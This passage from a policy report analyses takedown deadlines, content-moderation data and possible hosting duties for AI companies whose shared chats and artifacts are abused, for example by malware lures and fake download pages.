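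A request like that should fail, since a rude article about a politician is not an intimate image. This makes the Act harder to abuse than copyright law, under which a complainant can claim almost any text or picture. A human reviewer needs only a few seconds to see whether a picture shows nudity, but a platform that gets thousands of requests may leave the job to software.

The more realistic danger is to lawful images that do show nudity. A stalker could pose as an adult performer and have her videos removed, which would cost her income. News photographs are also at risk, because the criminal part of the Act excludes images that are "a matter of public concern" but the removal part doesn't. A photograph of a topless protest could therefore qualify for removal if someone in it objected, even though publishing it would not be a crime. A newspaper's own website would normally be exempt, but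 its account on X would not.

The platform has little reason to resist in such cases, because it risks $53,088 if it wrongly keeps the image and almost nothing if it wrongly removes it. It may restore the image if a user protests, but it then faces the same risk again.

Copying the counter-notice from copyright law would be a mistake, though. An abusive former partner could swear that the victim had consented, and she would then have to sue to keep the pictures offline. Keeping the image offline while an employee reviews the objection would be safer. The performer would still lose some income during the review, but she could prove who she is and get her videos back.

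Nobody knows how often any of this happens. The Act doesn't require platforms to publish anything about the requests they receive. These requests name victims and give the addresses of the images, so they shouldn't go in a public archive like Lumen, the source of the figures on faulty copyright notices. But platforms could, without exposing anybody, publish how many requests they received, how long they took to handle them, how many they refused, and how many images they later restored. The FTC already wants them to give every request a number, so counting would be easy.

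Without such totals, the public record will probably underrepresent wrongful removals, because the FTC's website collects complaints from people whose removal requests a platform ignored but has no equivalent form for people whose lawful pictures a platform removed.

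## How long illegal content stays up, and what deadlines do

The usefulness of the Take It Down Act's 48-hour limit depends on how long images have already been online when someone reports them. The best figures on this come from the European Union, where the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to send the European Commission a record of each decision to remove or restrict content. The Commission publishes these records in a database.

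### Delays on five platforms

Each record gives the dates when someone posted the item and when the platform acted, and the difference is the takedown delay. In *Audit of takedown delays across social media*, Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025) collected the 2024 records of items that platforms had explicitly classified as illegal. They kept five social media services that had enough such records and left out X because its data showed suspicious patterns.

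They then fitted a *survival curve*, P(t) = exp(−t/τ), to each platform's delays, where P(t) is the share of items still online t days after posting and τ (tau) is the mean delay. The curve assumes that an item is equally likely to come down on any given day, however long it has been up. If τ is six days, about 37% of items last longer than six days and about 10% longer than two weeks. The last column of the table is calculated from the curve.

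| Platform | Records | Mean delay (τ) | Still online after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 90,409 | 6 days | Under 1% |
| Facebook | 8,613 | 31 days | 38% |
| Instagram | 3,005 | 87 days | 71% |
| Snapchat | 2,142 | 136 days | 80% |
| YouTube | 408,400 | 286 days | 90% |

The real data contain more very long delays than this curve allows for, so Truong and colleagues call their estimates optimistic.

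The table doesn't rank the companies fairly, because each deals with a different mix of content. About 92% of YouTube's records concern copyright, and a copyright owner may take years to find a copy. Hate speech stayed up about as long on YouTube (12 days) as on TikTok (10 days), but defamation stayed up for 36 days on YouTube and five on TikTok. Fraud, the category most like the malware pages, stayed up longest on TikTok, at 54 days. YouTube's estimate for privacy violations is 2,362 days, or about six and a half years, which probably reflects complaints about old videos more than slow handling.

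The platforms wrote these records themselves, which limits what anyone can learn from them. Platforms don't have to decide whether an item breaks the law, and for more than 99% of the content in the database they cite their own terms instead. The audit leaves out illegal content removed under a company's terms, such as a scam deleted within minutes, which may make companies look slower than they are. It also leaves out illegal items that nobody ever removed, which makes companies look faster. Some entries are wrong, including nearly 3,000 TikTok records that gave 1 January 2000 as the posting date, long before TikTok existed. A company that is only a host, as OpenAI may be for shared links, doesn't have to send any records.

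Platforms report much shorter times when they count from the notice. In their 2024 reports under the Digital Services Act, most gave a median response time below 24 hours. Truong and colleagues infer, probably correctly, that much of the delay comes before anyone detects or reports the item. The two sets of figures aren't exactly comparable, though. The reports don't separate out illegal content, and a median doesn't show how long the slowest cases took.

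If platforms take about a day on average to respond to a notice, a law that made the response instantaneous would shorten the mean delay by about a sixth on TikTok and by a third of 1% on YouTube. Truong and colleagues want platforms to record the time of the notice as well, so that the response time can be measured instead of guessed.

### How delay affects spread

To measure the effect of such delays, Truong and colleagues simulated a social network of about 10,000 accounts, with 1.8 million follower links taken from Twitter data. The simulated users post messages and reshare what appears in their feeds, favoring popular and recent items. A small share of the messages is illegal. At each step, the program deletes each illegal message with a fixed probability, chosen so that the average lifetime of these messages is τ. For each value of τ they tested, from two hours to 739 days, Truong and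 colleagues ran the model 70 times without removals and 70 times with them.

When the average delay before removal was under nine hours, removal cut the spread of illegal content by 95 to 100%. With an average delay of a day, it cut the number of users who saw any illegal message by only about 60%. Beyond 46 days, it did almost nothing to reduce the amount of illegal content in circulation. Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube all have delays longer than 46 days.

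The model behind these numbers treats illegal messages as no more interesting than legal ones. If people actually share them more eagerly, delay does more damage than the model suggests. The model also describes a feed of posts from accounts that people follow, where most views of a post come early. People find YouTube videos through search years after they were uploaded, so removing one on day 100 still prevents many views. The 46-day limit therefore probably doesn't hold for YouTube, although Truong and colleagues apply it there.

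### Pages that get their visitors from ads

A malware lure on a shared AI page is more like the YouTube video than the post in a feed. Nobody reshares it, and visitors arrive for as long as the attackers pay for advertising. If they arrive at a steady rate r, the expected number of visits is r multiplied by the average time the page stays up:

expected visits = ∫₀^∞ r · exp(−t/τ) dt = r × τ

Halving the removal time τ therefore halves the visits, whether the host goes from two days to one or from 60 days to 30. As long as the ads are running, removal still prevents further visits.

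The fake Claude download page of July 2026 drew 7,100 views in about two days, or nearly 150 an hour. The following estimates are only illustrative, because Huntress did not give the hour it notified Anthropic and the real traffic was surely uneven. Suppose someone had reported the page 12 hours after it went up. A host that used all of a 48-hour limit would have removed it at hour 60, after about 9,000 views, more than the page actually got. With a three-hour limit, the total would have been about 2,250. If a host with no deadline had taken two weeks to respond, the total would have been about 52,000.

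A 48-hour deadline would have prevented nothing in July, because Anthropic removed the page within about two days anyway. The deadline would help only when a host would otherwise take longer to act on a report. Visits to the fake Homebrew page roughly doubled between AdGuard's report and the page's removal, so a much larger share of the exposure came after the report than seems to be the case on the big social networks.

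The formula doesn't account for attackers replacing the pages they lose. Suppose they need ten minutes to publish a new chat and point their ads at it. A lure will then be online 99% of the time if the host takes a day to remove each page, and 86% of the time if it takes an hour. Google's checks on new ads probably make the real gap longer. Slowing the attackers' return further, such as by making new accounts wait before they can publish a page, could do as much good as removing pages faster.

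### Lawful comments that disappeared

A host that works faster may also delete more lawful material by mistake. The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University that campaigns for free expression, tracked deleted comments for *Preventing “Torrents of Hate” or Stifling Free Expression Online?* (2024). It chose 60 of the largest Facebook pages and YouTube channels of news media and politicians, 20 each in Germany, France and Sweden. For two weeks in each country in June and July 2023, its software collected the comments every eight or ten minutes and noted which had disappeared.

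Of 1,276,731 comments, 43,497 disappeared, or about 3.4%. Lawyers from each country checked random samples of the missing comments against national law. Depending on the sample, between 87.5% (YouTube in France) and 99.7% (Facebook in Germany) were legal. On average, more than 56% were ordinary opinions without insults, such as support for a controversial candidate.

These percentages do not measure over-removal. The software couldn't detect whether Facebook, the page's owner or the commenter had deleted a comment, and people often delete their own, for instance because of a typo. Other deleted comments were spam or abuse, which platforms' rules often forbid even where the law allows it. The software also watched only the comments under posts less than 48 hours old, so it missed anything that came down later. If Facebook takes a month on average to remove illegal content, as Truong and colleagues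 estimate, the study may have missed much of what Facebook removed for good reason.

The study shows that clearly illegal comments are rare on these pages. In the German Facebook sample, they made up 0.3% of the comments that vanished, or about two in every 100,000 comments posted. A filter for something this rare will mostly catch lawful comments unless it is extremely accurate.

### How sure a host should be

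In many cases a host can't know whether an item is illegal, so it has to decide how sure is sure enough. Let p be the probability that the item is illegal, H the harm of leaving it up if it is, and C the cost of removing it if it is lawful. Leaving the item up has an expected cost of pH, and removing it has an expected cost of (1 − p)C. Removal is the better choice when pH is greater than (1 − p)C, which is the same as

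p > C / (C + H)

For a suspected malware page, H might be 99 times as large as C, since wrongly removing a harmless page only loses the user a link. The host should then remove the page if there is more than a 1% chance that it is malicious. In Anna Keller's case, if she really was convicted of fraud, the page warns future tenants, and removing it might do about as much harm as leaving up a false accusation. The threshold is then 50%.

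A platform weighs its own costs instead, such as the Take It Down Act's penalty of up to $53,088. Suppose, for illustration, that wrongly removing a picture costs the platform $50 in lost goodwill. If the full fine were certain, the threshold for removal would be 50 / (50 + 53,088), or about 0.1%, and the platform would delete a picture that it was 99.8% sure was lawful. If the FTC imposed the full fine for one failure in 100, the expected fine would be about $531 and the threshold about 9%. A higher expected fine lowers the threshold, while a penalty for wrongful removal would raise it.

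A deadline instead limits how much the host can learn about p. Given a week, an employee could ask Keller for an extract from her criminal record and go from 50/50 to near certainty. Given three hours, the employee has little more than the complaint itself, and many copyright complaints are doubtful. If fines have already pushed the threshold close to zero, the host will delete nearly everything it didn't have time to check.

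The harm from waiting depends on the number of visitors. A week's review might mean a few dozen more readers for the page about Keller, but it would have meant about 25,000 more views of the July artifact, which reviewers could have recognized for what it was in less time. Truong and colleagues similarly propose that platforms remove only the obvious cases at once, take time over the rest, and reduce the visibility of doubtful items in the meantime. A shared link doesn't appear in a feed where it could be demoted, but the provider could put a warning in front of the page or suspend the link until someone has decided whether to remove it.

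### Germany's two deadlines

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), passed in 2017, gave large social networks 24 hours after a complaint to remove obviously illegal content and seven days for other illegal content. Leuzinger, in an article for The Future of Free Speech, puts the maximum fine at €50 million. The law punished systematic failure to follow the rules rather than single wrong decisions, and it allowed more time for hard cases. Both features gave networks less reason to delete too much than a large fine per item would have.

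Some evidence suggests that the companies met the deadlines. In their 2022 reports for Germany and for Austria, which had a similar law, platforms said that they removed 80% of illegal content within 24 hours, according to Truong and colleagues. The Digital Services Act has since replaced the fixed limits with a duty to act "expeditiously", and the median response is still under a day. The deadlines may have had little effect on speed, or companies may have kept the staff and systems they built to meet them. These figures aren't enough to tell which, because one is a share of illegal content and the other is a median for all content.

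The Future of Free Speech suggests that NetzDG may explain why nearly all the German comments that disappeared were legal. Its figures support this only in part. On YouTube, 11.5% of comments disappeared in Germany, compared with 7.2% in France and 4.1% in Sweden, as one would expect if the law made companies over-cautious. But on Facebook, where the same law applied, only 0.6% disappeared in Germany, about half the French share. Alkiviadou (2025), in *Moderating Hate or Moderating Rights?*, also argues that tight deadlines and vague legal terms lead companies to remove lawful speech. The argument is plausible, but she works for the same think tank, so it isn't independent support for the study.

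### France's annulled law

France tried to go further. According to the Library of Congress (2020), the Avia law, which parliament adopted on 13 May 2020, would have required the largest social networks and search engines to remove "clearly illegal" hateful content within 24 hours of a notice. Terrorist content and child sexual abuse material would have had to come down within one hour of a request from the authorities.

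More than 60 senators referred the law to France's Constitutional Council, which struck down both deadlines on 18 June. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2020), the Council considered one hour too short to assess whether a publication was unlawful. Truong and colleagues add that hosts could not have waited for a judge, even though it is often not obvious whether a post is illegal. Digital Watch's *French Constitutional Council strikes down Avia Law* quotes the Council's conclusion that the restriction on free expression was not "necessary, adapted nor proportionate".

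According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the remaining parts of the French law were an observatory for online hate, a specialist prosecution authority and a simpler way to report illegal content. Since the deadlines never applied, the French case offers an argument about haste but no data on what the deadlines would have done. The argument is also weaker for content that is easy to judge. A reviewer can recognize a fake download page well within an hour, but might not be able to judge an angry post about immigration in a day.

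### India's three hours

India's amended IT Rules, which took effect on 20 February 2026, cut the time for obeying an official order from 36 hours to three and the time for acting on certain complaints from 24 hours to two, according to Bar and Bench's *Centre amends IT Rules to regulate AI generated content* (2026). The amendments also extend the takedown rules to AI-generated content. An order against a shared chat would presumably carry the same three-hour limit if Indian law treats the AI company as a host.

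The three-hour clock starts with an order from a public authority, so the company doesn't decide whether the content is illegal. Whether the system makes mistakes depends mostly on the many officials who use it. Vengattil and Kalra (2026), in *What is Modi's automated takedown law*, explain that only two ministries and the courts could order removals until 2023, when the government gave the power to federal and state agencies, including the police. Singh (2026), in *'Bid to eliminate the messenger'*, reports that police inspectors in two districts sent the freelance journalist Sachin Gupta notices against his posts on X. Gupta says that senior officers in both districts told him they knew nothing about the notices.

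The February amendments also require the largest platforms to use automated tools to find and remove content "exactly identical" to what an authority has already ordered them to remove. This requirement may matter more than the deadline. In the first half of 2026, Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India, about 130 times the 41,357 of the previous six months.

Meta attributes the jump to the search for identical copies rather than to more orders, which fits the other figures. According to Singh, Meta's restrictions in India had already nearly tripled in the year before the change, but that rise is small by comparison. Business Today's *India seeks takedown of nearly 3 lakh social media posts* (2026) reports that Indian authorities flagged about 298,000 web addresses to all platforms from March to July. Even if all of them were on Facebook or Instagram, they would equal only about 5% of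 Meta's total.

A large total does not prove that Meta removed lawful posts. Meta restricted 20.6 million items in Indonesia in the same period, and says over 20 million of them concerned alleged illegal gambling. The evidence of mistakes in India comes from particular posts. The youth wing of the Congress party, the main opposition, sued Meta and the government on 25 November over posts that Meta had made unavailable in India. They included a birthday greeting, a wedding invitation and a tribute to the father of Rahul Gandhi, the party's leader. According to the petition, the posts had only Gandhi's name or photograph in common.

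People other than Congress supporters were also affected. The legal news site LiveLaw went to court to get back two Instagram videos about Supreme Court proceedings (LiveLaw, 2026). *India's Opposition Party Takes Meta's Automated Takedowns to Court* (Sinha, 2026) reports that Instagram restricted the account of the political cartoonist Satish Acharya from September to October. No court has ruled on any of this yet. Meta opposed the youth wing's petition on 3 December, and the Delhi High Court adjourned the case until 18 January.

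A search for exact copies shouldn't block a birthday greeting. Perhaps Meta's software compares pictures rather than whole posts. If an authority once ordered the removal of a post that used a common photograph of Gandhi, the software might then block that photograph everywhere. This is a guess, since Meta has said little about how the system works beyond calling it an unprecedented technical effort that it is still refining.

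The short deadline makes such mistakes harder to catch. Iyer (2026) writes in *Meta Streamlines State Censorship in India with Automated Takedowns* that Meta has reportedly connected its systems directly to the government's portal for orders, so that removals happen without employee review. The rules require "appropriate human oversight" of the automated tools, but three hours leaves little time for it. In the cases Iyer cites, Meta mentioned only a "legal request" or an "automated system" in its messages to users. It did not say who had asked for the restriction or why, and it offered no appeal, which makes it hard for users to correct a mistake.

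It is difficult to say how much of the damage the three-hour limit did. India shortened the deadline and, on the same day, introduced the duty to find copies. The number of official orders was also rising, and nobody has separated the effects of the three changes.

Makers of AI tools have particular reason to follow the Indian cases. Meta's *India*, the company's page on restrictions there, attributes over 22,000 of the items from the second half of 2025 to court orders about AI-generated content on local politicians, which was more than half of the total even before the new rules. An AI company that hosts such content could receive the same orders. It would also have to decide what counts as a copy. If Anthropic searched its artifacts for the fake Homebrew guide and its software matched only the sentences the attackers had copied from Homebrew's real instructions, it would remove legitimate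 guides along with the fake ones.

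## Seven possible duties compared

Besides setting deadlines, lawmakers could require AI companies to answer complaints properly, check items before publication or change how sharing works. The table compares seven possible duties, each with an incident that shows the need for it. It also covers small providers, because criminals use them too. In April 2026, for instance, Trend Micro investigated a phishing attack that relied on the sharing feature of Kuse, a free AI web app.

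| Duty | What the provider does | Case for it | Likely error | Cost to a small provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice and action alone | Decides on each report | Patient named in a shared Claude chat | Believes a false report, or never answers | Low, unless someone sends reports in bulk |
| Deadline for all content | Acts on every report within a fixed time | Malicious Claude chat still online five days after its exposure | Deletes doubtful items unchecked | High, if the limit is a few hours |
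| Deadline for narrow categories | Does this only for content such as intimate images | Nudity reports that X left unanswered for three weeks | Removes lawful nudity | Moderate, mostly weekend work |
| Check at sharing | Scans an item when the user presses Share | Scam chat that Claude recognized and testers could still share | Flags harmless pages | Low to moderate |
| Design rules | Changes the domain, labels, search settings, link expiry or treatment of ad traffic | Grok chats on Google | Breaks old links, puts readers off honest pages | Low |
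| Identity checks and bans | Verifies publishers and excludes repeat abusers | Attackers who kept replacing lost Claude links | Bans honest users, shuts out anonymous ones | High |
| Safeguards against wrongful removal | Gives reasons, hears objections, acts on false complaints, publishes statistics | Anthropic's notice that disabled 8,100 repositories | Helps scammers and abusers to contest removals | Moderate |

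### Complaints and deadlines

The large AI companies already accept complaints about shared pages. According to OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?*, people can report a ChatGPT conversation without signing in. Anthropic's *Report, block, and remove content from Claude* describes a report button on shared content and a separate web form. Mistral, a French AI company, asks people who complain for the full link, their reasons and usually their name and email address.

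A reporting form is of little use if the provider doesn't reply. *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, describes a September 2025 test of the form that OpenAI offers users in the EU. Researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and reported 20 ChatGPT answers about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. In two weeks they received one reply, which did not identify the report it answered. All 20 reports came from one account, so a single fault could explain the missing replies. The reports also concerned private answers, which the EU's notice rules probably don't cover. But Anna Keller might have to use the same form to report the tenant's shared chat.

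Even the largest platforms struggle with replies. The accounting firm KPMG compared the independent audits that the Digital Services Act requires of them. In 43% of the 2024/2025 reports, the auditors gave a negative opinion on whether the service promptly told people its decision and how to challenge it.

Bulk complaints make this work harder. Automattic, which owns WordPress.com, says in its *Transparency Report Update* (2026) that a company called Enforcity sent it 838 unusable copyright reports in six months. The reports were AI-generated and concerned material Automattic did not host. Automattic suspects that such senders are paid for each report, valid or not. At ten minutes each, the 838 reports would take one employee about three and a half weeks. Reading complaints by hand is still feasible at a moderate volume, and Automattic says it has not used automation for the EU notices it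 receives about its blogging service Tumblr.

A removal deadline for all content would force companies to act, but it would also rush decisions in doubtful cases like Keller's. A three-hour limit would require someone to be on duty 168 hours a week. That is more than four full-time jobs before holidays and sick leave, so a small company would probably automate its deletions or drop its share button. The CCDH test supports a gentler rule that requires companies to answer every report within, say, two weeks, but lets them leave content up if they are still unsure about it.

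Short removal deadlines make more sense for categories that a reviewer can judge quickly, such as the intimate images covered by the 48-hour rule. Lawmakers could extend that rule to the share features of chatbots, which it probably does not cover now. Fake download, login and outage pages that imitate the provider are also quick to judge. A host usually has to work out whether a company authorized a page that carries its name, but Anthropic already knows that it does not distribute Claude through a stranger's artifact. A small provider could avoid night shifts by suspending the reported page automatically and reviewing it in the morning, though a false report would then take an honest user's page offline overnight.

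### Sharing settings as they are now

Some of the cheapest changes concern the settings themselves. The three largest chatbot companies have made different choices for ordinary conversations.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal accounts | Anyone with the link can read | Invited email addresses by default, or anyone with a public link | Anyone with the link can read |
| Life of a public link | Until the user deletes it | Until the user turns it off | Six months by default |
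| Business accounts | Members of the same workspace | Signed-in colleagues, and invited outsiders if an administrator allows it | No public links unless an administrator allows them |

The six-month limit comes from Google's instructions as of April 2026, and the rule for organizations comes from Google (2026). OpenAI doesn't let users restrict a personal link to named people.

Expiry would greatly reduce the number of forgotten chats that strangers can still find, but it would not stop a malware campaign, which needs a page for only a few days. If users of a service share a million chats a day and never delete any, a six-month limit leaves about 180 million online at any time and a 30-day limit leaves 30 million. With no limit, the total keeps growing. Expiry would also break links in old forum posts and footnotes, so users should be able to extend the limit for a chat they want to keep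 public.

Private defaults also matter for tools that build whole apps. The security firm Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible items made with Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify, according to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026). About 5,000 of them, or 1.3%, contained sensitive corporate data. Employees with no security training had often published these apps without company oversight or basic access controls.

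Anthropic already runs artifacts on a separate domain behind the claude.ai address. Showing visitors that domain's address would take some redesign, mainly for artifacts that use a visitor's Claude account.

Labels could also be much plainer. Anthropic sensibly advises people to treat someone else's artifact like a file from an unknown sender, but the advice appears in a help article that a visitor from a Google ad is unlikely to read. The artifact itself displays only the "user-generated and unverified" label. A full-screen notice like Gemini's pop-up would reach that visitor. People would soon click past the notice if every page had one, so the provider should probably show it only to visitors who arrive from ads. It could tell them that a stranger made the page and that the company offers no downloads there. Customers who advertise a shop they built with ChatGPT Sites would need an exception.

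### Identity checks and bans

Some services require almost no information from the people who publish on them. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found phishing sites made with an AI website builder that required neither an email address nor a phone number. Moonlock's testers opened their Claude account with only an email address.

Requiring proof of identity would stop careless attackers, but probably not organized ones. The ads for the fake Homebrew page came from a publisher that Google had verified, and criminals can buy or steal accounts that have already passed a check. Someone who wants to share a chat about an abusive employer may also reasonably refuse to hand over a passport. Anthropic has started asking for identification in "a few use cases", according to a copy of its help text in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification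 Updates*. The copy does not indicate that sharing is one of them.

AI companies can ban accounts without checking users' identities, and they ban many. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million it banned in the previous six months (Anthropic, 2026).

| | July to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
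| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Successful appeals | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 3.3% | 10.6% |

The earlier column comes from Anthropic's January figures. Bans may have become less accurate as their number grew, or the company may have become more willing to admit mistakes. These numbers also cover every kind of violation, including use from countries that Anthropic doesn't serve, so they are of little use for judging shared pages. Still, they show that tens of thousands of people wrongly lost their accounts in half a year, and some of those who never appealed were surely innocent too.

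A milder measure would remove the publishing feature but leave the account active. For example, new users could share only by email invitation for their first week. They could still share with friends, but could not link to an output in an advertisement aimed at strangers. A patient attacker would prepare accounts a week ahead, so the rule would make attacks harder without ending them.

### Checks when a user presses Share

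When someone presses Share, the provider knows far more than a web host that receives a finished page. It can see whether the model wrote the text or the user pasted it in and asked for an exact copy. It also knows how old the account is, what name it uses and whether other accounts have just shared the same text.

OpenAI uses some of this information. Its EU transparency report for 2024 describes a specially trained *classifier* (software that sorts content into categories) that runs on shared conversations and custom GPTs. OpenAI says it can block a chat from being shared or disable an existing link. Its *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* adds that one flagged prompt or answer may be enough to prevent sharing.

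The 2024 report gives harassment, self-harm, violence and sexual content involving minors as examples of the classifier's categories. An installation guide containing a malicious command fits none of them, which may be why such guides got through. OpenAI also checked custom GPTs when their creators first made them shareable, and used a separate classifier to find GPT Store entries that impersonated known brands. The "Plus 5.6" GPT still reached victims in 2026. By then OpenAI's tools included reasoning models and blocklists, according to its *Transparency & content moderation* (2026).

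Anthropic does most of its checking before users share their outputs. Its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes special versions of Claude that look for violations while a user chats. Pluto Security found that Anthropic doesn't scan the pages that Claude Code publishes. Anthropic does refuse public links to artifacts that connect to other websites or contain unchecked uploads.

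Since July 2025, Lovable has checked for malicious projects as users type their prompts and has scanned published projects daily, according to Proofpoint. Lovable says it blocks about 1,000 projects a day, according to a Dark Reading article reposted by CISO2CISO. It gives no figure for honest projects blocked by mistake, so outsiders can't judge how well the system works. OpenAI's claim that a 2024 update improved its classifier by 42% has the same problem, because a relative improvement doesn't show how often the classifier is wrong.

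### A million shares a day

Even an accurate classifier makes many mistakes when its target is rare. Suppose users share one million items a day, one in 10,000 is a malware lure, and the classifier catches 95% of the lures but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless items. These numbers are invented, since no company publishes the real ones.

On these assumptions there are 100 lures, of which the classifier finds 95 and misses five. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless items, or about 10,000. The chance that a flagged item is really a lure is therefore

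95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

If the company blocked everything the classifier flagged, it would stop about 105 honest users for each lure. Even if leaving up a lure did 99 times as much harm as blocking a harmless page, blocking every flagged page would be slightly worse than doing nothing. At that ratio, removal is justified only if a page has at least a 1% chance of being a lure, and a flagged page's chance is slightly lower.

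*Human review* removes most of the errors but takes a lot of staff time. If each flag takes two minutes, the day's flags require about 336 hours of work, or 42 people on eight-hour shifts. Reviewers who are right 99% of the time would block 94 lures and 100 harmless pages. At 95%, they would block 90 lures and 500 harmless pages, so tired or hurried staff could undo much of the benefit. Review is easier for a small company. With 1,000 shares a day, it would get about ten false flags, which one person could check in 20 minutes, and a real lure only every ten days or so. It wouldn't have to build a classifier, since OpenAI offers a public version of its classifier.

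A *warning screen for visitors* needs no reviewers and lets every visitor continue. Suppose it turns away 80% of the people who would have fallen for a lure and 10% of the readers of an honest page. If all pages had equal traffic, the effect would match removing 76 lures and 1,000 honest pages, or about 13 honest pages per lure, compared with 105 for automatic blocking. The real percentages are unknown because apparently nobody has tested such a screen on visitors to AI pages.

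A second signal helps more than either. Suppose 90% of lures get visitors from paid ads and only one honest page in 1,000 does. If the company blocks only flagged pages that also receive ad traffic, it stops about 86 lures and ten honest pages, so about nine in ten blocks are correct. Trend Micro recommended this combination to Anthropic. The estimate assumes that honest flagged pages are no more likely to have ads than other honest pages. If one in 100 of them had ads, the company would block about 100 honest pages, and fewer than half of its blocks would be correct. Ad traffic also appears only after the first visitors have clicked, so the company has to keep checking pages after publication.

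The same classifier would work much better against accidental exposure, because sensitive data are much more common than malware. If 1.3% of shared items contained sensitive data, as in the Red Access sample of apps, the classifier would flag about 12,350 items correctly and 9,870 wrongly, so more than half of its warnings would be right. A message to the person who presses Share, such as "This chat appears to include someone's medical report", would then be worth the interruption. It would not stop a criminal, who would press Share again.

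Providers can find exact copies of known material without such guesswork. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first half of 2026, and 84% of them came from comparing uploads with fingerprints of known abuse images. Its classifier for new images produced 13%. A search for copies of a reported lure could be just as precise if it compared only the malicious command or web address, though attackers would then change the address.

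### What the company may read

In the EU, a law requiring companies to check every shared page for anything illegal would probably count as general monitoring, but a narrower duty might not. In 2019 the Court of Justice allowed national courts to order Facebook to remove copies of a post those courts had already found unlawful, and in *Russmedia* it accepted advance checks for sensitive personal data. A duty to look for copies of a reported lure would resemble the Facebook case.

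Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* points out that US federal law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material they know about but, for constitutional reasons, expressly does not make them search for it. If the government compelled the search, a court might treat the company as acting for the police, who usually need a warrant, and exclude the evidence. A voluntary search avoids this problem, even though it may use the same software.

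Checking the published copy intrudes little on privacy, since the user has just chosen to let others read it, but a system that reads the whole conversation for context also reads what the user kept private. A woman might, for example, share one useful answer from a long chat about her divorce. OpenAI and Anthropic already run software over private conversations, so an automated check at sharing intrudes only a little further, while an employee reading the divorce chat intrudes much more. Reviewers could usually decide from the published page, the age of the account and the number of identical shares, without opening anything private.

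The risk of mistaking an honest chat for a lure is also considerable. Many honest users paste a suspicious email into a chatbot, ask whether it is a scam, and share the answer to warn their relatives. The shared chat contains a phishing message and a scam warning, just like the lure that Moonlock made. But Moonlock's account name and text imitated Apple, while the honest user asked a question.

### Protecting the person who shared the page

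OpenAI and Anthropic have promised some protection against bad complaints. Anthropic may, after a warning, stop processing notices from people who often send clearly unfounded ones, and OpenAI reserves a similar right. Both rules follow Article 23 of the Digital Services Act, which binds only platforms. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* also cites Article 24(1), another platform rule. OpenAI evidently accepts platform duties for part of its service, perhaps only the GPT Store, so extending them to shared links should not be a great burden.

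The promises to give reasons are vaguer. OpenAI says it "may" explain an enforcement decision, although EU law generally requires hosts to do so. It accepts appeals by email. Automattic goes further by telling users about complaints against them unless the law forbids it, and it says it routinely resists demands that threaten free expression. Lawyers and private individuals have cited both the Digital Services Act and the GDPR in asking Automattic to remove allegedly defamatory posts, so a stronger right to complain does lead to more attempts at abuse.

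Victims also need a right to challenge decisions, because a platform can wrongly refuse to remove something. HateAid (2025), a German organization that supports victims of online abuse, asks for better access to redress, more consistent decisions in dispute settlement and reform of how regulators certify trusted flaggers. Letting either side appeal is the most practical way to satisfy both. During an appeal, a suspected malware page, like an intimate image, should stay offline, while an accusation like Keller's could stay up behind a notice that it is disputed.

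Penalties for false complaints may silence frightened victims if an honest mistake could lead to a fine. Suspending senders like Enforcity after repeated false notices avoids that problem. It won't stop a person who sends one malicious complaint under a false name, so the company still has to read complaints critically.

Published statistics are the one safeguard that victims' advocates and civil liberties writers both want. *Hey Platforms* recommends that companies publish basic totals for Take It Down Act requests and name the agents who file requests for others, which would expose anyone sending requests in bulk. The European Commission already has a standard template for moderation figures, so a small company would not need to design its own.

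The figures need to be comparable, and companies need to be honest about how they calculate them. OpenAI says in its cover letter that it calculates the median response time for a broad category by taking the median of the subcategory medians, regardless of how many reports each subcategory contains. Suppose 900 reports about one kind of scam take an hour each and ten about another take 99 hours each. The published median for scams would be 50 hours. It would also be 50 hours if the 900 reports took 99 hours each and the ten took an hour each. A company should publish the number of reports and the slowest tenth of its response times beside the median.

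### Whether checking should cost a provider its protection

A company that scans shared pages learns more about them than one that doesn't. If the law treated every flag as actual knowledge, the company in the worked example would be deemed to know of about 10,000 illegal pages a day, even though nearly all the flagged pages would be harmless. It would have to delete them all or stop scanning, a choice much like the one Prodigy faced in 1995. Article 7 of the Digital Services Act removes much of this risk in Europe, but it leaves open when a scan result counts as knowledge.

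The company's duty to act should depend more on how likely the page is to be illegal than on whether anyone there has looked at it. A flag that is right 1% of the time should not count as evidence that the company knew. If the company's systems also show that visitors are arriving from ads, and the page is about 90% likely to be a lure, the company has little excuse for leaving it up, even if no employee has read it. An employee who recognizes a fake Claude download page and does nothing clearly has actual knowledge. Claude's "Scam Warning" alone should not count as knowledge, because honest people asking about scams trigger many of these warnings.

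A company could exploit this rule by never combining its signals, to avoid ever being sure of anything. Regulators could respond by fining a company that ignores strong evidence it already holds, as they can now fine one that fails to run a reporting system. The exemption would still cover the five lures in a hundred that the classifier missed. Removing the exemption whenever a system performs badly would be a poor remedy, because it would punish companies that try.

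In the United States, whether a host checks matters less for text that users supply, because Section 230 protects the host either way. Copyright is an exception, because a reviewer who opens a picture and sees Chewbacca may give the company red-flag knowledge of infringement. If the model invented a false accusation, the company probably has no immunity to lose by checking, and a record of sensible checks could help it show that it was not negligent.

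## What hosting duties add to the control of AI misuse

By the time a provider takes down a shared page, the user already has the text or picture and has shown it to other people. The provider could have prevented this earlier, when the model answered or when the company's systems checked the account. Search engines, advertising companies and the police may also have a chance to intervene. Hosting duties are worthwhile if removal catches misuse that gets past the other stages or helps those stages work better.

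### Where misuse can be stopped

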